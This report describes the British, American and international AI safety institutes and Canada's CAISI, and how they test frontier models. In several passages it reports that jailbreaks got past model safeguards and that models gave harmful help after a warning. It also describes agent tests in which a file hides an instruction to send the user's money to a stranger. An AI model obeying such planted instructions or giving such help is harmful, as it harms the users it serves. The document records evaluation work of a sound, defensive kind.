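# The later AI safety institutes: Canada, France, India, Kenya and Australia

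## What is an AI safety institute, and who had one before these five countries?

An AI safety institute is a government body, or a body with a government mandate, that studies and tests advanced AI systems for risk. It usually has no power to regulate them. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. Between November 2024 and November 2025, Canada, France, India and Australia announced their own institutes, while Kenya joined the international network of such bodies without announcing one. All five governments could look at the British and American institutes before deciding whether to copy any part of them.

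Testing is central to an AI safety institute's work. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or how well its safeguards hold. Testers might give a model a long list of biology questions and compare its score with that of human experts. They might give it software tools and a computer to break into, and count how often it succeeds. Or they might try to get around its restrictions with prompts, which is called jailbreaking. The models tested are frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

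The rest of an institute's work is research and sharing information. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper of the British body, listed three functions: running evaluations, doing basic safety research, and passing findings between governments, companies, academics and the public. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) compared the British, American and Japanese bodies and listed the functions as research, standards and cooperation, with evaluations forming part of each. It included standards because the American and Japanese institutes also write voluntary guidance for industry.

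An AI safety institute usually cannot license a model, ban it or fine its developer. According to its founding paper, the British institute "is not a regulator", would not certify any system as safe, and would take no responsibility for decisions to release one. Researchers at the Washington think tank CSIS hoped, in *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), that institutes might grow into something like the American road safety agency, which crash-tests cars and awards them stars. That comparison overstates the institutes' role, because the road agency also sets binding standards, can order recalls, and gives buyers the kind of safety judgment that the British institute had expressly declined to give.

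An institute mostly tests what developers agree to hand over. Araujo and colleagues thought government status helped it get access, since a company that refuses may face legislation. Governments also hold secret knowledge about weapons and cyber-attacks that outside testers cannot get. A body without regulatory powers can stay small and avoid much political trouble, but it depends on the companies' goodwill. By 2024, critics had already complained that the institutes were too close to the industry they examined.

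### Two institutes in one week

The British institute grew out of a taskforce. In April 2023 the government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with an initial £100 million, and in September it renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce. The chair, Ian Hogarth, recalled in the institute's *Fourth progress report* (UK AISI, 2024) that the science ministry had one AI researcher when he arrived in June 2023. The science secretary told a parliamentary committee in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (Donelan, 2023) that Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had announced the institute on 26 October. It opened on 2 November, the last day of the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park. Its remit was narrower than the taskforce's. Markson (2023) reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* that safety research and testing moved to the institute, while the ministry kept the work of finding uses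 for AI in public services. By May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical researchers. Sources disagree about its budget. Araujo and colleagues gave £100 million until 2030, whereas CSIS, relying on its own sources, put it at about £50 million a year, which would use up £100 million in two years.

The United States announced its institute on 1 November 2023, a day before the British launch, and started with far fewer resources. The U.S. Department of Commerce placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards (*At the Direction of President Biden*, 2023). The announcement coincided with the commerce secretary's visit to the Bletchley summit. To support an executive order President Biden had signed that week, the institute was to help develop standards for testing models and authenticating AI-generated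 content, and to provide places where researchers could run tests. It became operational only in early 2024, and by that autumn it had $10 million and around a dozen staff, according to Araujo and colleagues. It also lacked a basis in statute. In October 2024, companies including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI asked Congress to authorise it in law before the end of the year, but Congress did not.

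Other governments followed quickly. *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes* (Mohanty and Bharadwaj, 2024) reported that people were calling this the "Bletchley effect". Japan set up an institute in February 2024 within its Information-technology Promotion Agency, and said the institute would do no research and development of its own. Singapore gave the role to an existing centre at Nanyang Technological University, the Digital Trust Centre. South Korea announced its plans at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, with a government-funded electronics research institute as the host. The European Union's AI Office, launched in early 2024, contains a safety unit that does an institute's work, but unlike the others, the office also enforces the EU's AI Act.

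The five later governments had no single model to copy. A country could recruit a new team, add a unit to its standards agency or rename a university centre, and other governments would treat the result as an AI safety institute.

### What the first institutes had published by November 2024

UK AISI wrote in *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* that there had been "no playbook" for what such a body should be. By then, a government starting from nothing had at least some guidance to follow.

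The most usable part was software. On 10 May 2024 Britain released Inspect. The UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024) described it as a library that lets testers examine specific capabilities of a model and produce a score. It covers what a model knows, how well it reasons and how far it can act on its own. Anyone could download it without permission. A companion collection of evaluations, Inspect Evals, followed on 13 November. Singapore also had a testing toolkit, Project Moonshot.

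Published test results were scarcer. UK AISI released its first on 20 May 2024, covering five language models already in public use. It tested whether the models could help with cyber-attacks, had expert knowledge of chemistry and biology, could act autonomously, and resisted jailbreaks. It found that even basic jailbreaks got past the safeguards. But the institute identified the models only as Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow, so officials in other countries could learn its methods and rough results but not which company's model had done worst. It also said it had tested a frontier model before its release, and promised to share more about that work later.

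NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2024), which appeared on 19 November, was the first full account of such a test. It describes separate but complementary tests by the American and British institutes of a model that the developer Anthropic had released on 22 October. The institutes compared the model with its predecessor and two models from OpenAI. On 40 public cybersecurity challenges, the American team found that the new model solved 13 (32.5%) and the best of the comparison models solved 14 (35%). The British team used 47 challenges, 32 of them private, and found the opposite order at what it called apprentice level, where the new model solved 36% and the best of the others solved 29%. NIST warned that small differences might fall within the margin of error, and a difference of one challenge out of 40 surely does.

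Other findings were firmer. Both teams got past the version of the safeguards they tested, and in most cases the Americans did so with publicly available jailbreaks. The Americans also gave the model bioinformatics tools for its biology questions, and with them it sometimes beat the human experts. Britain withheld its biology results. The methods were probably more useful to a new institute than the scores. The technical report, NIST (2024), is more than 40 pages long and includes an appendix on how the American team developed the AI model that graded answers about safeguards. The institutes called their findings preliminary and said they had worked with limited time and resources. They shared the findings with Anthropic before the release, but in their public summary they named no change that Anthropic made in response.

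This access depended on agreements. On 29 August 2024 the American institute signed memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive major new models from each company before and after their public release. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, noted that the memoranda were not legally binding. Britain relied on promises that leading companies had made at Bletchley. Neither arrangement obliged a developer to deal with anyone else, so it was unclear whether a smaller country could get the same terms.

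In July 2024 the American institute published draft guidelines on the misuse of powerful general-purpose models, covering the kinds of attacker a developer should expect, how to set risk thresholds, and how to prevent model theft. By that autumn it had also gathered a consortium of about 280 members, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024). The British institute ran the secretariat for the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, published in May 2024, in which representatives of 30 countries, the EU and the UN summarised the evidence on risk.

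This is a respectable first year, but most of the work came from one country. As late as October 2024, Araujo and colleagues judged that only Britain had published significant work on concrete evaluations. A later government could learn from the record how to run a test, how many specialists to hire and what a developer might agree to, but not whether any of this made AI safer. Neither institute had publicly identified a release that its tests had stopped or delayed, and neither had the power to stop one. How much a government could learn also depended on when it decided. Canada's government pledged C$50 million for an institute in April 2024, before Britain had published any test results, whereas a government deciding in late 2025 had two years of work to read.

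By then the founders had also renamed their institutes. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, and UK AISI later said the new name reflected a "more focused remit". In June 2025 the United States renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

### Learning and emulation

Political scientists who study how policies spread between governments distinguish learning from emulation. Learning means adopting or designing a policy based on evidence of how it worked elsewhere. Emulation means adopting a policy, whatever its results, because respected countries have it and having it marks membership of their group.

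A town council might introduce a charge on plastic bags through learning or emulation. It is learning if its officials see that litter fell after a neighbouring town introduced a charge, notice that market traders there struggled to collect it, and exempt them. If the council adopts the charge because the region's admired towns all have one and it wants to be seen as one of them, without anyone asking what happened to the litter, it is emulating them. Shoppers would initially pay the same few pence in either case.

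The two councils have different incentives after the vote. The first wanted less litter, so it has a reason to count the litter, pay for inspectors and change the charge if it fails. The second got most of what it wanted on the day of the vote, so spending more on the scheme would bring it little further credit, and it may not notice if the shops stop charging.

An AI safety institute can have the same problem, and its results are much harder to see than litter. If a government set one up because of what the British and American tests had shown, it is fair to ask whether the new body has testers, access to models and published findings. If a government mainly wanted to join the countries that have an institute, the announcement may have achieved that, and an empty office two years later would be a failure for the public but not much of one for the minister.

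An institute's size is a poor guide to whether its government learned from earlier institutes or copied them for appearances. Japan planned to use evaluations that other institutes had developed, and a careful official in a country with less money than Britain and no leading AI company could have decided to do the same. Motives can also mix within one government, since a science ministry may want the tests while a foreign ministry wants a seat in international discussions. Telling learning from copying takes evidence from each country about what officials knew and what they then built. Even an institute founded for appearances can hire capable people, and they may do useful work there.

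## What does membership of the international network require?

The founding documents of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes require members to have a government office that works on AI safety and to be willing to take part. They set no fee, entry test or enforceable duty. They also do not require an AI safety institute, so Australia, France and Kenya could become founding members before any of them had announced one.

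### From Seoul to San Francisco

The network originated in the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which the UK government published on 21 May 2024, during the AI Seoul Summit. The statement expresses world leaders' "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners". Eleven parties signed it: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It lists things that cooperation "may include", such as sharing information about models, monitoring safety incidents and building evaluations together, but sets no timetable and assigns no tasks.

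The signatories already took a broad view of what counted as an institute, so a country could take part without founding a new body. They commended "public and/or government-backed institutions, including AI Safety Institutes". In the main summit text, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), leaders supported institutes, research programmes "and/or other relevant institutions".

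The list changed in September 2024, when the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the secretary of state, Antony Blinken, confirmed the founding members. CSIS noted that Kenya had been added and that Germany and Italy had been left out, but gave no reason. The European Commission's seat does not by itself explain the omissions, because France is also in the EU and got its own seat. Technical capacity seems unlikely to be why Kenya was included and Germany was not. Geography probably helped Kenya, since it was the only African country on the list and the members were about to promise to engage countries "in all regions of the world".

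The ten members launched the network in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Jackson (2024) reported in *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* that regulators, AI developers, academics and civil society leaders attended, and that the meeting came with more than $11 million for research into AI-generated content.

### What the members signed

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024) opens by limiting membership to "AI safety institutes and government mandated offices that facilitate AI safety and evaluation". The statement defines neither kind of body, so a government-mandated office could be a team in a ministry, a public laboratory, or one official assigned to follow the subject.

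The members signed as countries, and the statement does not record which office represented each. Australia's Department of Industry may have represented that country. Its *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes Australia's part in one of the network's tests and lists the outside researchers it called on. France had no obvious office in November 2024. CSIS pointed to a partnership between two public research bodies, the metrology laboratory LNE and the computer science institute Inria, announced in May 2024 to develop ways of testing general-purpose models. By 2026 INESIA, the French institute, was writing for the network under its own name.

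Kenya's office is harder to identify. The network's test reports name four Kenyan contributors but not their employers. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, write of "Kenya's AI Safety Institute" and credit it with a permanent evaluation team and a multi-year mandate, but not with dedicated computing power. Shortly before the launch, CSIS had counted Kenya among the members that had yet to say clearly whether they would set up an institute. The mission statement covers both institutes and offices, so it does not settle which description fits.

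The members then set out four areas of work. They planned to advance research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, build common practices for testing it, develop shared ways of interpreting test results, and share information and tools with countries at every level of development. The paragraph on each area contains the phrase "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". A member could keep all its domestic test results to itself, or run no tests at all, without breaking a promise.

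The statement also has no rules on admission, voting or expulsion. Before the launch, CSIS had assumed the network would work by consensus, or by letting members opt in to projects, because nobody had agreed on anything else. It recommended that newcomers show "a minimum degree of expertise and capacity" before joining, and that members who contributed more have more say. Neither recommendation appears in the mission statement.

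In practice, members mostly share testing software, translated questions, scoring guides and the time of people who can read the answers. This helps small institutes, but it does not solve their problem of getting access to AI companies' models. The mission statement does not entitle members to test a model before its release.

Membership therefore mainly requires staff time, and each government decides how much to commit. It also follows that Australia, France and Kenya did not need an institute to join. If the Australian and French governments later wanted one to raise their standing, they were seeking more than membership, which they already had.

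### The pilot: one model, three different scores

The joint testing exercises are the best evidence of what members do. The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot in October and November 2024, in time to present it at the launch. As they explained in *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, they gave Llama-3.1 405B, an open model, three public sets of questions. One contained school maths problems, another tested reading and included questions with no answer, and the last tested the model in fourteen languages. The teams acknowledged that the maths and reading questions were probably too easy to separate good models from better ones, but they mainly wanted to learn how to test together rather than to assess the model.

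The maths results showed why this needed practice. All three teams gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, but it scored 96.4% in the American test, 94.8% in the British and 89.9% in the Singaporean. The teams met weekly, compared code and transcripts, and traced the differences to how their software picked out the final answer and to limits on how long the model's reasoning could be. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

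The gap was larger on the reading test, though no team had made a mistake. The model scored 82.7% in the American test, 77.5% in Singapore's and 73.3% in Britain's. The Americans had asked the model to reason step by step and spent longer refining their instructions, while the other two teams used basic ones. A nine-point gap between two competent teams testing the same model is a good reason not to rely heavily on a score from only one institute.

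The model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. But the American team, which ran the language test, wrote its worked examples only in English, so the test may have widened the gap. The other members gave "input" to the pilot, but the report does not record what Australia, Canada, France or Kenya each did.

### Ten languages and an unreliable judge

Singapore, Japan and Britain led a larger exercise to test whether a model's safeguards hold up outside English. The members presented it in Paris on 11 and 12 February 2025. Singapore tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2, two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The languages were Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The members translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking.

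Another language model then judged whether each answer was acceptable, and people who knew the language judged the same answers. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. By the human marks, one model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time on average and the other 73.7%, but the paper does not identify which model got which score. Safeguards were usually a little weaker in other languages than in English, and jailbreaks were the worst problem. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model handled only about half of the jailbreaking prompts acceptably. In Kiswahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points.

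The judge was the weak part of the method. It disagreed with the human markers in 18.9% of Japanese cases, 15.0% of Telugu cases and 10.6% of Mandarin cases. Most often, the model had opened with a warning and then given harmful help anyway, and the judge accepted the response because of the warning. In their Paris summary, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), the members said such discrepancies arose especially in languages with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. The full figures don't fit that explanation well, since Japanese had the highest rate of disagreement and Kiswahili was not among the six languages above 5%. The ranking may not mean much, because each language had only one test run and most had few markers. It is safer to conclude only that people still need to check the judge.

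Canada handled Cantonese and Farsi. According to its notes, machine translation into Cantonese kept producing Mandarin, so a native speaker had to rewrite much of it. Some prompts also did not make sense in Canada. One treated T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* as protected by copyright, but the Canadian copyright had expired at the start of 2016, so there was no violation for the model to refuse. The Canadian testers urged the network to consider local law and culture when choosing its questions.

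Britain led a separate cybersecurity strand. It ran Mistral Large on Cybench, a public set of hacking tasks, and on an internal benchmark that France had developed. Britain ran each of the French benchmark's 13,000 prompts ten times, which accounts for 130,000 of the tests. The Paris summary gives no success rates for either benchmark. It reports that using a single testing tool, Britain's Inspect, saved the members time that they had lost in the pilot.

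### Testing agents

The members published their next exercise on 17 July 2025 to accompany a meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). It covered AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those on cybersecurity.

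*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. Singapore tested two unnamed models, a larger closed one and a smaller open-weight one, in English and eight other languages. The members dropped Cantonese and Malay and added Hindi. Adding up the tasks by source gives 79 on fraud and 79 on leaks. Some tasks asked the agent to do something plainly harmful, such as finding a fake passport. In others, the request was innocent but a file contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. Some requests were careless, such as one to post a batch of messages that included a password.

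An agent passed the harmful tasks by refusing them, but it failed an innocent task if it refused outright. Without the second rule, an agent that did nothing would get full marks. The tools were simulated, so no mistake could cost anyone money, but this also made the tests less realistic.

Two models served as judges this time. Adan and colleagues, citing the published results, report that the judges disagreed with human markers in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the judge, and usually most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. These figures are worse than those from the Paris exercise, but judging a chain of actions is harder than judging one answer, so they do not show that the judges had become less reliable.

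The exercise also led to a joint study by Singapore and South Korea. Members had noticed that agents could mishandle sensitive data even when nobody was attacking them, and *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) examined this problem using 12 routine office tasks, such as setting up a new employee. The two institutes had met through the network, and its founders had hoped for roughly this kind of collaboration.

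### Who did the work?

Adan and colleagues recorded what each member had done from the published reports. India took part in none of the exercises. The record from 2025 for the other four countries is as follows.

| Country | Languages and safeguards, February 2025 | Agents, July 2025 | Ran models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Ran its own tests in Mandarin; helped analyse the cybersecurity results | Ran cybersecurity tests; added measures; checked marking; translated and marked | In both |
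| Canada | Translated, marked and analysed Cantonese and Farsi | Did the same for Farsi; helped analyse the cybersecurity results | None recorded |
| France | Supplied a cybersecurity benchmark; marked and analysed French | Supplied tasks and tools; ran its own variations; tried another prompt for the judge; translated and marked French | In July |
| Kenya | Marked and analysed Kiswahili | Wrote ten fraud tasks and their tools; translated, marked and analysed Kiswahili; helped analyse the cybersecurity results | None recorded |

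Having an institute does not predict which countries did the technical work. Canada had one throughout 2025 but has no recorded model runs. Australia had not announced one, but it ran models in both exercises and, by Adan and colleagues' estimate, had 14 credited contributors in July, more than Singapore or Britain. It relied partly on organisations outside its industry department, which for the February exercise drew on Data61 (part of the national science agency, CSIRO), the University of New South Wales and three smaller organisations. CSIS had expected countries like Australia and Kenya to contribute in "more specialized ways" while the mature institutes did most of the work, which was about right for Kenya but wrong for Australia.

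Adan and colleagues are more critical. They argue that a member who supplies language skills and tasks, while another government runs the models and sets the scoring, takes part without learning to test models on its own. Their main example is Kenya, which brought local concerns into the exercise by writing new tasks on phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform. Adan and colleagues want every participant to have direct access to the models and to lead at least one part of the work.

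This seems a fair description of Kenya's position, but it understates the importance of the marking. The automated judges' faults came to light only because people fluent in each language checked their output. Adan and colleagues also acknowledge that the reports may leave out some of the smaller members' work, and that Canada, and possibly Kenya, may have chosen their roles. A Canadian team with strong linguists had no obvious need to repeat runs that Singapore was already doing.

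### A new name and a narrower purpose

In the first week of December 2025, the members met in San Diego, alongside the AI research conference NeurIPS, and renamed their network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The trade news service MLex noted in its headline that the network had dropped the word "safety". Britain and the United States had already removed it from the names of their institutes that year.

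In its press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the UK government attributed the change to the members' long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. It spoke of public trust, adoption, jobs and new business. In their mission statement a year earlier, the members had said they would help governments understand the risks of advanced AI and suggest ways to reduce them. How the members describe themselves has changed more than what they do together, because the joint exercises had always been about how to test, and the members had warned readers in Paris not to treat the results as a verdict on any system's safety.

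Britain also became the network's coordinator, a role it holds through 2026. The published descriptions give it the job of shaping the members' shared work and turning it into written guidance, but no power over the other members. The United States remains involved. NIST (2026) said that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which hosted the San Diego meeting, would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network, and that the emerging consensus reflected much of the center's work.

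That consensus appeared in February 2026, in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The members agreed on eight points:

- Evaluators should decide what they want to find out before they build a test.
- They should report their methods fully enough for others to repeat the work.
- They should choose between measuring a model's best performance and its likely performance in ordinary use, and set up the test accordingly.
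- They should check their results for faults, for example by reading transcripts.
- They should report each evaluation separately.
- They should make the main findings clear to non-specialists.
- They should state how uncertain the results are and make tests resemble real use.
- They should consider different languages and cultures.

Several of these points follow from the joint exercises. The pilot had shown why teams need to agree on settings and read each other's transcripts, and the Paris exercise had shown why languages matter. All eight points concern how to conduct and report a test, and none covers what result should worry a government or what it should do next.

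Members and companies left five questions open. Four were how to choose what to test when money and people are short, how much to publish when details could help an attacker, how flexible a standard report should be, and how to test a whole AI system and not just the model inside it. The fifth was whether an evaluator needs a "risk model", an account of how the thing it measures could lead to real harm. That is a large question for bodies that governments set up to study risk to leave open after two years.

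### Who belongs in late 2026?

The members met again in Seoul in mid-2026, alongside another research conference, and completed their first guidance document on good practice. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes it as advice for independent evaluators on choosing benchmarks, making results comparable, getting a model to perform as well as it can, and keeping proper logs. The document builds on guidance from NIST.

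Three institutes also took up questions left open in February. Singapore's wrote about testing whole systems. Canada's argued that evaluators should be open about their aims and methods but withhold dangerous test material and details of jailbreaks. France's INESIA advised evaluators with few resources to first ask what decision a test will inform, and to start with simple tests before paying for more expensive ones. Canada and France were now writing under their institutes' own names, although writing an essay requires far less equipment than running a test.

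Adan and colleagues looked for joint exercises published up to October 2026 and found none after July 2025. The members are still Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. India is not a member, although the members planned to meet at its AI Impact Summit in February 2026. By then they had tested models in two of India's languages, Telugu and Hindi, without an Indian institution taking part.

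## How is Canada's institute built, and what has it done?

The Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI) is an office in the federal innovation department that relies on two older organisations for most of its research. Since November 2024 it has funded a fair amount of academic work and signed agreements with several governments and one AI company. Its record of testing frontier AI is much more limited. Neither its web page nor the department's summaries of its work mention a frontier model that it has tested and reported on by itself.

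### From Bletchley to Montréal

Canada's interest began the week Britain and the United States announced their institutes. François-Philippe Champagne, then the innovation minister, raised the idea of a Canadian institute in an interview at the Bletchley summit, according to Hemmadi (2024) in *Canada just launched its own AI safety institute*. The federal budget of April 2024 set aside C$50 million over five years, about 2% of a C$2.4 billion package for AI. Champagne launched CAISI in Montréal on 12 November 2024, eight days before the network's first meeting opened in San Francisco.

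The Government of Canada's launch release, *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), listed misuse first among the reasons for the institute, with disinformation, cybersecurity breaches and election interference as examples. Champagne also argued that people who trust AI will use it more, which will raise productivity. His department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), briefed him for questions in Parliament. ISED's *Question Period Note* (2024) adds bioweapons and the difficulty of getting capable systems to pursue the objectives that people set. It also cites the Bletchley Declaration, the statement on AI risk that governments signed at the summit. The OECD's *Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI Canada)* (2026) calls the institute a direct response to commitments that Canada made there.

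Neither the release nor the note cites any findings from the British or American institute. This is only weak evidence of copying, since ministers seldom justify a budget item with test results. But the department clearly cared about standing. In its note, dated 13 days after the launch, it already credited CAISI with a "key role" in San Francisco.

Some thought had gone into the design, though. In *Initial Takeaways from the Canadian AI Safety Institute Launch*, da Mota and Cass-Beggs (2024) recognised many features that experts had recommended, among them their own think tank, the Centre for International Governance Innovation, which did so in April 2024.

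### An office, a charity and a research agency

CAISI has a hub-and-spoke structure, in which a small central office coordinates work that universities, companies and agencies carry out. The office, which is part of ISED, oversees the research agenda, coordinates policy and deals with institutes abroad. CAISI has no regulatory authority, and Research Money's *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* described its role as funding research and informing policy options. The institute's web page, ISED's *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, names no director and gives no staff numbers.

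More than half of the original money goes to the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a research charity in Toronto that already ran the national AI strategy. ISED's *Grants and Contributions* register records a C$27 million agreement running from 8 November 2024 to 31 March 2029. CIFAR uses the money to fund research projects across the country and to help the three national AI institutes (Mila in Montréal, the Vector Institute in Toronto and Amii in Edmonton) hire scientists who work on safety. The agreement's expected results include new knowledge, collaboration between institutions, trained researchers and useful material for policymakers, but not tests of any particular model.

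Catherine Régis of the Université de Montréal and Nicolas Papernot of the University of Toronto direct the CIFAR programme. A research council guides it, and in February 2025 the programme named nine further members, from the three national institutes, the National Research Council and the University of British Columbia. Brooks (2024), in *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute*, reported that CIFAR would take its first priorities from the international scientific report on AI safety led by Yoshua Bengio, the founder of Mila. Bengio then led one of the first ten projects CIFAR funded. Canada has few senior researchers in this field, so some overlap between advisers and grant recipients is hard to avoid, but that overlap is still a good reason to publish how the programme chooses its projects.

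The National Research Council, the federal government's research agency, runs the other stream of work. It takes on projects that ministers want, especially in cybersecurity, and joint projects with institutes abroad. Da Mota and Cass-Beggs expected some of this work to be classified. If so, the public record would understate what CAISI has done.

CIFAR's C$27 million appears to come out of the original C$50 million. That would leave the office and the National Research Council C$23 million to share over five years, or less than C$5 million a year. This can support a capable small team, but the team would have to choose its tests carefully.

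### Following a grant

CIFAR had its priorities by the launch and its research council by February 2025. In June it announced ten "Catalyst" grants of C$100,000 each for high-risk research. iNFOnews' *Safety institute announces research projects as global focus shifts to AI adoption* lists a tool to detect foreign interference among the funded projects. This was probably CIPHER, a project on disinformation.

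The project aims to help civil society groups spot and counter coordinated disinformation campaigns, using software to find suspicious patterns and people to make the final judgment. In January 2026, *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) reported that the team "is developing" the system. The article gave no trial results, so there is no public measure yet of how many campaigns the system catches or how often it wrongly flags innocent people. The project had not yet had the impact that the article's title claims, though the programme shouldn't be blamed for this, since seven months and C$100,000 are rarely enough to finish a product.

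Among the other first-round projects, Bengio's dealt with the hidden reasons behind language models' decisions. Others dealt with models that memorise private information from their training data and with ways to align AI systems with human values. In November 2025 CIFAR added two longer projects, which it calls Solution Networks, on AI-generated evidence in Canadian courts and on dialect bias, where a model serves speakers of some varieties of a language worse than others.

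CIFAR counted 12 projects and C$2.4 million in awards for 2025. If the total covers only the ten small grants and the two networks, the networks together received C$1.4 million. By the end of 2025, about a quarter of the agreement's term had passed, and the awards came to 9% of its value. The comparison is a little unfair, because CIFAR also spends money on scientists' posts and new programmes usually start slowly. Even so, most of the research money was still to come, and CIFAR announced over C$1 million in further AI safety awards in March 2026.

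Less information is available about the government's own stream. ISED's *Question Period Note* (2025) reports 13 projects with the National Research Council, on subjects such as deepfake detection, safe robots, autonomous agents and new benchmarks, but gives no titles, budgets or results. The note is dated 15 September 2025 but mentions events in November, so the count is probably from the end of that year.

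In July 2025 CAISI also committed C$1 million, through CIFAR, to the Alignment Project, which the British institute runs to fund research on making AI systems behave as people intend. BetaKit reported that the partners had together committed C$29 million, and that the project would offer researchers grants, computing power and access to venture capital. Canada's contribution equals the total cost of the first ten Canadian grants.

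### What CAISI has published

Much of CAISI's published work is joint. It helped produce the network's test results and an inventory of risk assessment tools for the Paris summit in February 2025. CAISI and Australia lead the network's research on synthetic content (text, images, audio or video that AI has generated or altered) and published a research agenda on it in July 2025. CAISI also hosted the network's meeting in Vancouver that month.

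The institute's first blog post, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, appeared on 8 July 2026. It gives careful guidance on reporting tests, and its most useful passage is about uncertainty. Suppose a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. On a different set of similar questions, it could plausibly score anywhere between 74% and 89%. A rival that answers 87 correctly may therefore be no better, even though it would rank higher in a published list.

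The post also advises evaluators to keep a large part of each test private, because developers may train later models on questions that appear online. It recommends that they give developers and trusted governments more detail than the public gets, and that they disclose any relationship with the company whose model they test. The advice is sound, but it would be more useful alongside an evaluation in which CAISI had followed it.

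On the day the post appeared, CAISI and its South Korean counterpart announced an agreement to exchange information on risks, tools and test methods. In ISED's *Canada and Republic of Korea sign memorandum of understanding* (2026), the two institutes promise regular consultations and say they will "explore opportunities" to develop testing tools, but they do not name a model or set a date for a joint test.

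### Does it have access to frontier models?

Funding safety research is different from testing frontier AI. A professor who studies how models reason can often use an open model and publish a year later, but a government that wants to know whether a new model helps hackers needs access to that model, perhaps before its release, and people who can test it within weeks.

CAISI's mandate covers testing, but at the launch a senior official told Hemmadi that the government had not decided which risks to test for or whether to seek access to models before their release. The leading companies also had little reason to give Canada separate access, because they had pushed for the institutes to work together so that they would not have to submit their models to every one.

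By late 2025, the only company agreement ISED had reported was with Cohere, a Toronto developer of language models. ISED presents it as part of an effort to work with industry on "AI safety research and testing", but does not say which models CAISI may examine or when. According to BetaKit, Cohere would also work on "transforming" government operations with AI. The government would then be both Cohere's customer and a possible examiner of its models, a kind of relationship that CAISI advises evaluators to disclose.

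The clearest case of a request to a leading American developer followed a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, where Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people on 10 February 2026. OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT in June 2025 over worrying conversations but had not told the police. After meeting OpenAI's chief executive in March, the AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he would ask CAISI to examine the company's model and advise his office, as Global News reported in *OpenAI agrees to strengthen safeguards following B.C. mass shooting* (2026).

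Solomon's account of the access changed within weeks. On 10 April he said that CAISI had gained access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was working on a report, according to CityNews' *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026). On 30 April he said that the institute was still settling "the parameters of exactly what they're going to get", according to Narcity's *Ottawa to wait for OpenAI info on Tumbler Ridge*. He said the talks covered sensitive information about algorithms and described their progress as "probably a little beyond negotiating the info". The later statement is probably more accurate, because it is more detailed and less flattering to the government.

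CAISI received a request to examine OpenAI's safety procedures but, according to the public record, had not secured full access by the end of April. Its web page includes work from as late as July, but not the promised report.

The request had also changed. Solomon spoke of examining a model in March and protocols in April. The protocols were probably the better target. OpenAI's software had flagged the shooter's case, but human reviewers had decided not to refer it to the police, so the important question was what rules they followed. Solomon said on 30 April that the government needed to see OpenAI's information before it could regulate, which made CAISI's inquiry politically important. But a company's rules for reporting users would reveal little about whether its next model can help someone attack a power grid.

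CAISI's position with Anthropic is even less clear. In April 2026 Solomon met the company about Claude Mythos, a model the company had withheld from the public because of the cybersecurity danger. *Canada's AI minister says Anthropic withholding Mythos is 'responsible'* (Global News, 2026) reports that he called the discussions constructive and approved of the company's decision to let defenders use the model first. He did not announce any access for CAISI.

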